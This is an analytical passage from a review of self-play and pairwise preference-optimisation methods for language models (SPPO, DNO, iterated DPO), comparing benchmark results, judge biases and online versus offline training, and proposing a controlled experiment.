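The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The judge favours long answers, so the length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate the result at equal length. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained the same model with the DPO and IPO losses, using the same prompts, judge and method of choosing settings. They also included Snorkel, a published model trained with three rounds of iterated DPO from the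 same starting model, with the same prompts and judge.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Iterated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Iterated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| Snorkel (iterated DPO) | 17.1% | – | – | 26.4% | 2,736 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

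In the first round, all three methods learned from samples of the same starting model. SPPO gained 7.7 points and the other two each gained 6.7, so the choice of loss made a difference of about one point. Two thirds of SPPO's total gain came from that round.

The methods' scores diverge in later rounds, but their ranking doesn't depend on whether they aim for an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues say that IPO, applied repeatedly, can also solve for the Nash equilibrium, yet it finished 8.5 points below SPPO. DPO, which has no such guarantee, finished between them. The two versions of iterated DPO finished 4.1 points apart, more than SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the better one.

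PairRM supplied the payoffs in SPPO's game, so its preferences are the natural test of how well a policy has solved that game. IPO's final policy did best on this test, beating SPPO's final policy in 55.2% of comparisons and also beating every other model in the study. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited a bias in PairRM towards long answers, and that SPPO benefits from stronger regularisation. If so, SPPO scored higher with GPT-4 Turbo partly because it was less closely fitted to PairRM's preferences. That is a good reason to use SPPO's loss, but it is not evidence that a minimax winner writes better answers.

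PairRM can represent cycles, but its average preferences among the 11 models in the study contain none. A single score per model predicts the win rates well. For example, SPPO's final policy beat its second-round policy 57.7% of the time, and the second-round policy beat the starting model 72.2% of the time. From these two figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the final policy would beat the starting model 78.0% of the time, and the measured rate is 78.1%. These are averages over many prompts, so there could still be cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

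More accurate payoffs also made little difference. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst of the five samples, the final score was 28.3% instead of 28.5%. PairRM still ranked all five to choose the pair, but the size of the target depended on a single comparison.

PairRM can also improve the answers without further training of the language model. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the starting model and kept the one PairRM ranked highest, the win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. That increase is almost half of SPPO's gain over three rounds. A large part of SPPO's improvement may therefore come from PairRM's ability to pick out good answers, which would also help a score-based method.

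SPPO's lead is smaller on the other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, its win rate rose from 12.6% to 23.3%, compared with 20.7% for Snorkel. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59, level with Snorkel's 7.58. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average rose from 65.7% to 66.4% with SPPO and fell to 64.5% with Wu and colleagues' own iterated DPO. Most of DPO's decline came from school mathematics, which dropped from 41.9% to 32.3%.

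### Fresh samples

SPPO generates new responses in every round, while DPO in its original form trains on a fixed dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference by training policies with the same IPO loss in two ways. The offline policies learned from a fixed set of comparisons. The online policies learned from their own current responses, with winners chosen by a preference model fitted to the same comparisons, so this training used no additional human judgements.

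Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. They measured each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline, using a separate preference model as the ground truth. In every case, the win rate rose as training moved the policy away from the starting model, then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

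Tang and colleagues searched over settings for offline training but used fixed ones for online training, which favoured offline training in the comparison. However, they matched the policies by KL divergence rather than by computation, which favoured online training because it needs more computation to generate and judge responses.

Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the gap. Neither a wider range of responses nor better responses in the fixed dataset could convincingly explain it. Offline policies were better at classifying which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses. The gap also remained with a different type of loss and with larger models. Offline training improved when its data resembled the starting policy's own output, which is what an online method trains on at first.

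This experiment can't fully separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the preference game. Online IPO optimises towards the regularised equilibrium, while offline IPO trains against a fixed opponent, so both explanations predict the same result.

Online DPO helps separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of solving the game, because it uses fresh samples but assumes one score per response and usually settles away from the equilibrium. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and that both did much better than offline DPO. A policy can therefore benefit greatly from fresh samples without solving the game. A semi-online version, which updates the model that generates the responses less often, performed nearly as well as the fully online methods. SPPO and DNO also work this way, generating one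 batch of new responses per round.

**Why fixed data can mislead.** Swamy and colleagues use a two-word example to show what offline training can miss. A model has to complete the sentence "The (A) orbits around the (B)" with the words earth, sun or moon. The dataset contains one comparison, in which people prefer "moon, earth" to "moon, sun". Suppose the model usually begins with "moon" but says "earth" 5% of the time because of imperfect training. Now consider two rules for the second word:

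| First word | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| moon (95%) | earth | earth |
| earth (5%) | earth | sun |

Both rules produce the preferred sentence 95% of the time and never produce the rejected one, so any loss that depends only on the probabilities of those two sentences is the same for both rules. But in the other 5% of cases, Rule 1 produces the claim that the earth orbits around the earth, while Rule 2 produces a correct sentence.

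A model trained on its own samples would sometimes begin with "earth", and a competent judge would then prefer the ending "sun". Without such samples, one mistake can put the model in a situation its training data do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Swamy and colleagues call these compounding errors. The risk grows with the length of the response, since a model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token will make at least one in about 63% of its 100-token responses.

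This argument supports using fresh samples, and it applies equally if a reward model judges them. Swamy and colleagues note that repeating DPO often on newly collected comparisons would probably avoid most of the problem.

### DNO and its teacher

DNO's gains may also come from its teacher, the stronger model whose answers it trains on. In Rosset and colleagues' original work, GPT-4 Turbo supplied both the answers and the ratings. In their largest run, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo after six rounds. A smaller run reached a raw win rate of 25.0% after three rounds, compared with 18.2% for offline DPO and 8.0% for fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Responses at least doubled in length.

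Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation in 2026, based on runs from 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on 63,967 UltraFeedback prompts, again with a third of the prompts in each round. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated five of the policy's responses alongside its own answer. GPT-4o was also the opponent and the judge in the main test, which used AlpacaEval's prompts. The length-controlled win rates below are therefore not comparable with SPPO's:

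| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 7.1% |

The improvement carries over to new models. The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4% on the same test. Tsai and colleagues also trained the Llama model with SPPO and online DPO, and it ended slightly below its starting score, at 31.3% and 29.9% respectively. They tuned only the learning rate for these runs and draw no conclusion about either method.

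**What happens without each part.** In a separate set of runs with the Llama model, Tsai and colleagues changed one part of DNO at a time:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No answers from GPT-4o | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
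| No replay of older pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without GPT-4o's answers, DNO's gain over the starting model fell from 12.2 points to 5.3. This version of DNO is close to iterated DPO on the policy's own responses, and it scored about the same as offline DPO. The similar scores could be a coincidence, since the two runs used different data and amounts of training, but they suggest that GPT-4o's answers contributed a large part of the measured gain.

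The two versions that never let the policy's response beat GPT-4o's answer also did worse. As the policy improves, GPT-4o more often rates the policy's responses above its own. By the third round, the Llama model's response beat GPT-4o's in 7,602 new pairs and lost in 6,057. Always preferring GPT-4o's answer therefore trains the policy to avoid some of its better responses.

Replay mixes pairs from earlier rounds into the current round's data, so its apparent benefit conflicts with the idea that fresher samples are always better. The run without replay started from a fine-tuned checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a matched run with replay, which scored 44.9%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy without the older pairs returns to behaviour it had already learned to avoid. This resembles the cycling that can occur in self-play, but they measured only the scores, not whether the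 policy returned to such behaviour.

The most direct evidence about self-play comes from varying the number of samples per prompt. With one sample, every training pair sets the policy's response against GPT-4o's answer, so the policy never learns from comparing two of its own responses. This run scored 44.9% with about a tenth as many pairs as the five-sample run, which scored 43.9%. In DNO's theory, a response earns reward by beating the policy's own samples, but the practical method did just as well without those comparisons.

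Most of these effects appear only after the correction for length. The raw win rates of the five versions lie within 3.4 points of each other, and two of the four changes barely changed them. The correction took 4 to 7 points from the three versions with the shortest average responses and added 2 points to the full procedure, which had the longest, the reverse of what one would expect. A few extremely long outputs may have distorted the averages, and Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the correction for responses this long.

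Each result also comes from a single training run. The full procedure scored 45.3% in the main experiment and 43.9% in the separate set. A third run with the same minimum rating margin scored 37.7%, though it used different scripts and a limit on training steps. The spread among these three results, nominally from the same method, is almost as large as the effects in the table. Changing the learning rate shifted the win rate against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, by 5 to 10 points.

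### A familiar judge and a weak benchmark

Training on a stronger model's judgements can look more effective than it is if it isn't compared with fine-tuning on that model's answers. Sharma and others (2024), cited by Tsai and colleagues, found that much of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning from AI feedback came from using a stronger model to give feedback than to write the fine-tuning data. In the cases they studied, plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the full pipelines.

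This explanation could apply to DNO, but Tsai and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on GPT-4o's answers alone. Their fine-tuning baseline, trained on the best-rated answers already in UltraFeedback, reached 33.7%, but many of those answers came from weaker models. The explanation doesn't fit SPPO, which was trained without answers from a stronger model and used a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters.

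GPT-4o's several roles create another problem, because a judge may prefer a policy whose answers resemble its own. Li and others (2026) call this bias preference leakage. In each round, GPT-4o had written the preferred response in 23% to 67% of the new pairs. Li and others' measure of how far a judge favours models trained on related data averaged about 24% when one model was both judge and data source, and 3% to 9% when the two were different models from the same family. One can't simply subtract these figures from DNO's gains, because they come from other experiments.

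Training with a rater other than GPT-4o partly tests how much the gains depend on GPT-4o. The smaller Llama model gained 8.4 points instead of 13.6 when Llama 3.1 70B was the rater, and the Mistral model gained 9.5 instead of 11.7 with Mistral Large. This could mean that GPT-4o gives better ratings or that it is biased towards policies trained on its own ratings. GPT-4o was still the judge in the test, and Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

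SPPO is less exposed to leakage because PairRM guided the training and GPT-4 Turbo judged the test. The two models may still share biases, such as a preference for longer answers. If they do, a policy that learns to satisfy PairRM will also score well with GPT-4 Turbo.

AlpacaEval is also easy to manipulate. Zheng and others (2025) built a "model" that returned the same specially written text to every prompt. According to Tsai and colleagues, it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A high win rate, even after the correction for length, is therefore not enough to show that answers are good, although nobody has shown that SPPO or DNO exploits the benchmark in this way. Neither the SPPO study nor the DNO study asked people to compare the trained models' answers.

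### Comparisons that change only the objective

A fair test of the game formulation would compare two methods that share a starting model, samples, judge and amount of computation, and differ only in their objective. Wu and colleagues came closest by comparing SPPO, IPO and DPO, but each method trained on its own samples after the first round. The losses also differ in several ways, including whether they have a finite target.

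Other results suggest that the game is not the main cause of the gains. REBEL beat iterated DPO in tests that used ordinary rewards, and most of Pref-GRPO's gain came from changing the judge rather than from converting scores into win rates. Tsai and colleagues also mention SimPO, an offline method that assumes one score per response. Its reported score on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 44.7%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO. That comparison does not control for training data or tuning, but it shows that a score of this size does not require self-play.

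The robot experiments by Swamy and colleagues did compare SPO with a reward model while holding the rest of the method fixed. When the judge made no errors and the preferences contained no cycles, SPO did at least as well as the reward model, so its advantage there must have come from something other than handling cycles. This result may not carry over to language models.

Some published models, including Snorkel and the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, learn from pairwise judgements. Both cases suggest that developers find comparisons useful, but neither method solves a preference game. Snorkel used the DPO loss, and Beam's method compares responses with an anchor instead of the current policy.

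### An experiment that could settle the question

One could train four groups of policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts, pairwise judge, number of judgements and number of training steps. The first three groups would use fresh samples and the same learning algorithm, but different rewards:

| Group | Responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | fresh | win rate against the current policy |
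| Fixed opponent | fresh | win rate against the starting model's responses |
| Fixed score | fresh | one score per response, fitted once to the judge's comparisons |
| Offline | sampled once, before training | the same fixed score |

The score has to stay fixed in the third group, because refitting it often would remove the contrast with self-play. No group should use answers from a stronger model, and all groups should have the same tuning budget.

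Researchers would first measure how easily a rival can beat each final policy by training a new rival against each one for a fixed number of steps and recording how often the training judge prefers the rival's responses. Without this measurement, a null result would be hard to interpret, because the self-play policy might not have come any closer to a minimax winner than the others.

People would then compare the policies' responses directly, in pairs matched for length. If the true preference is 52% to 48%, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 4,900 independent comparisons, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. Repeating the training runs matters just as much. If the win rates of identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups takes about 16 runs in each. Each DNO run took Tsai and colleagues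 35 to 45 hours on four processors, so 64 runs of that length would need roughly 10,000 processor-hours.

The researchers should also use responses sampled before training to find the prompts on which the judge's preferences contain cycles, and report those prompts separately. Repeating each comparison would help distinguish real cycles from noise.

If solving the game helps, the self-play policies should be harder to beat, people should prefer their responses, and the advantage should be greatest where preference cycles are common. If the self-play and fixed-opponent groups do equally well and both beat the fixed-score group, the gain comes from pairwise judging rather than the changing opponent. If these three groups tie and beat the offline group, the gain comes from fresh samples.
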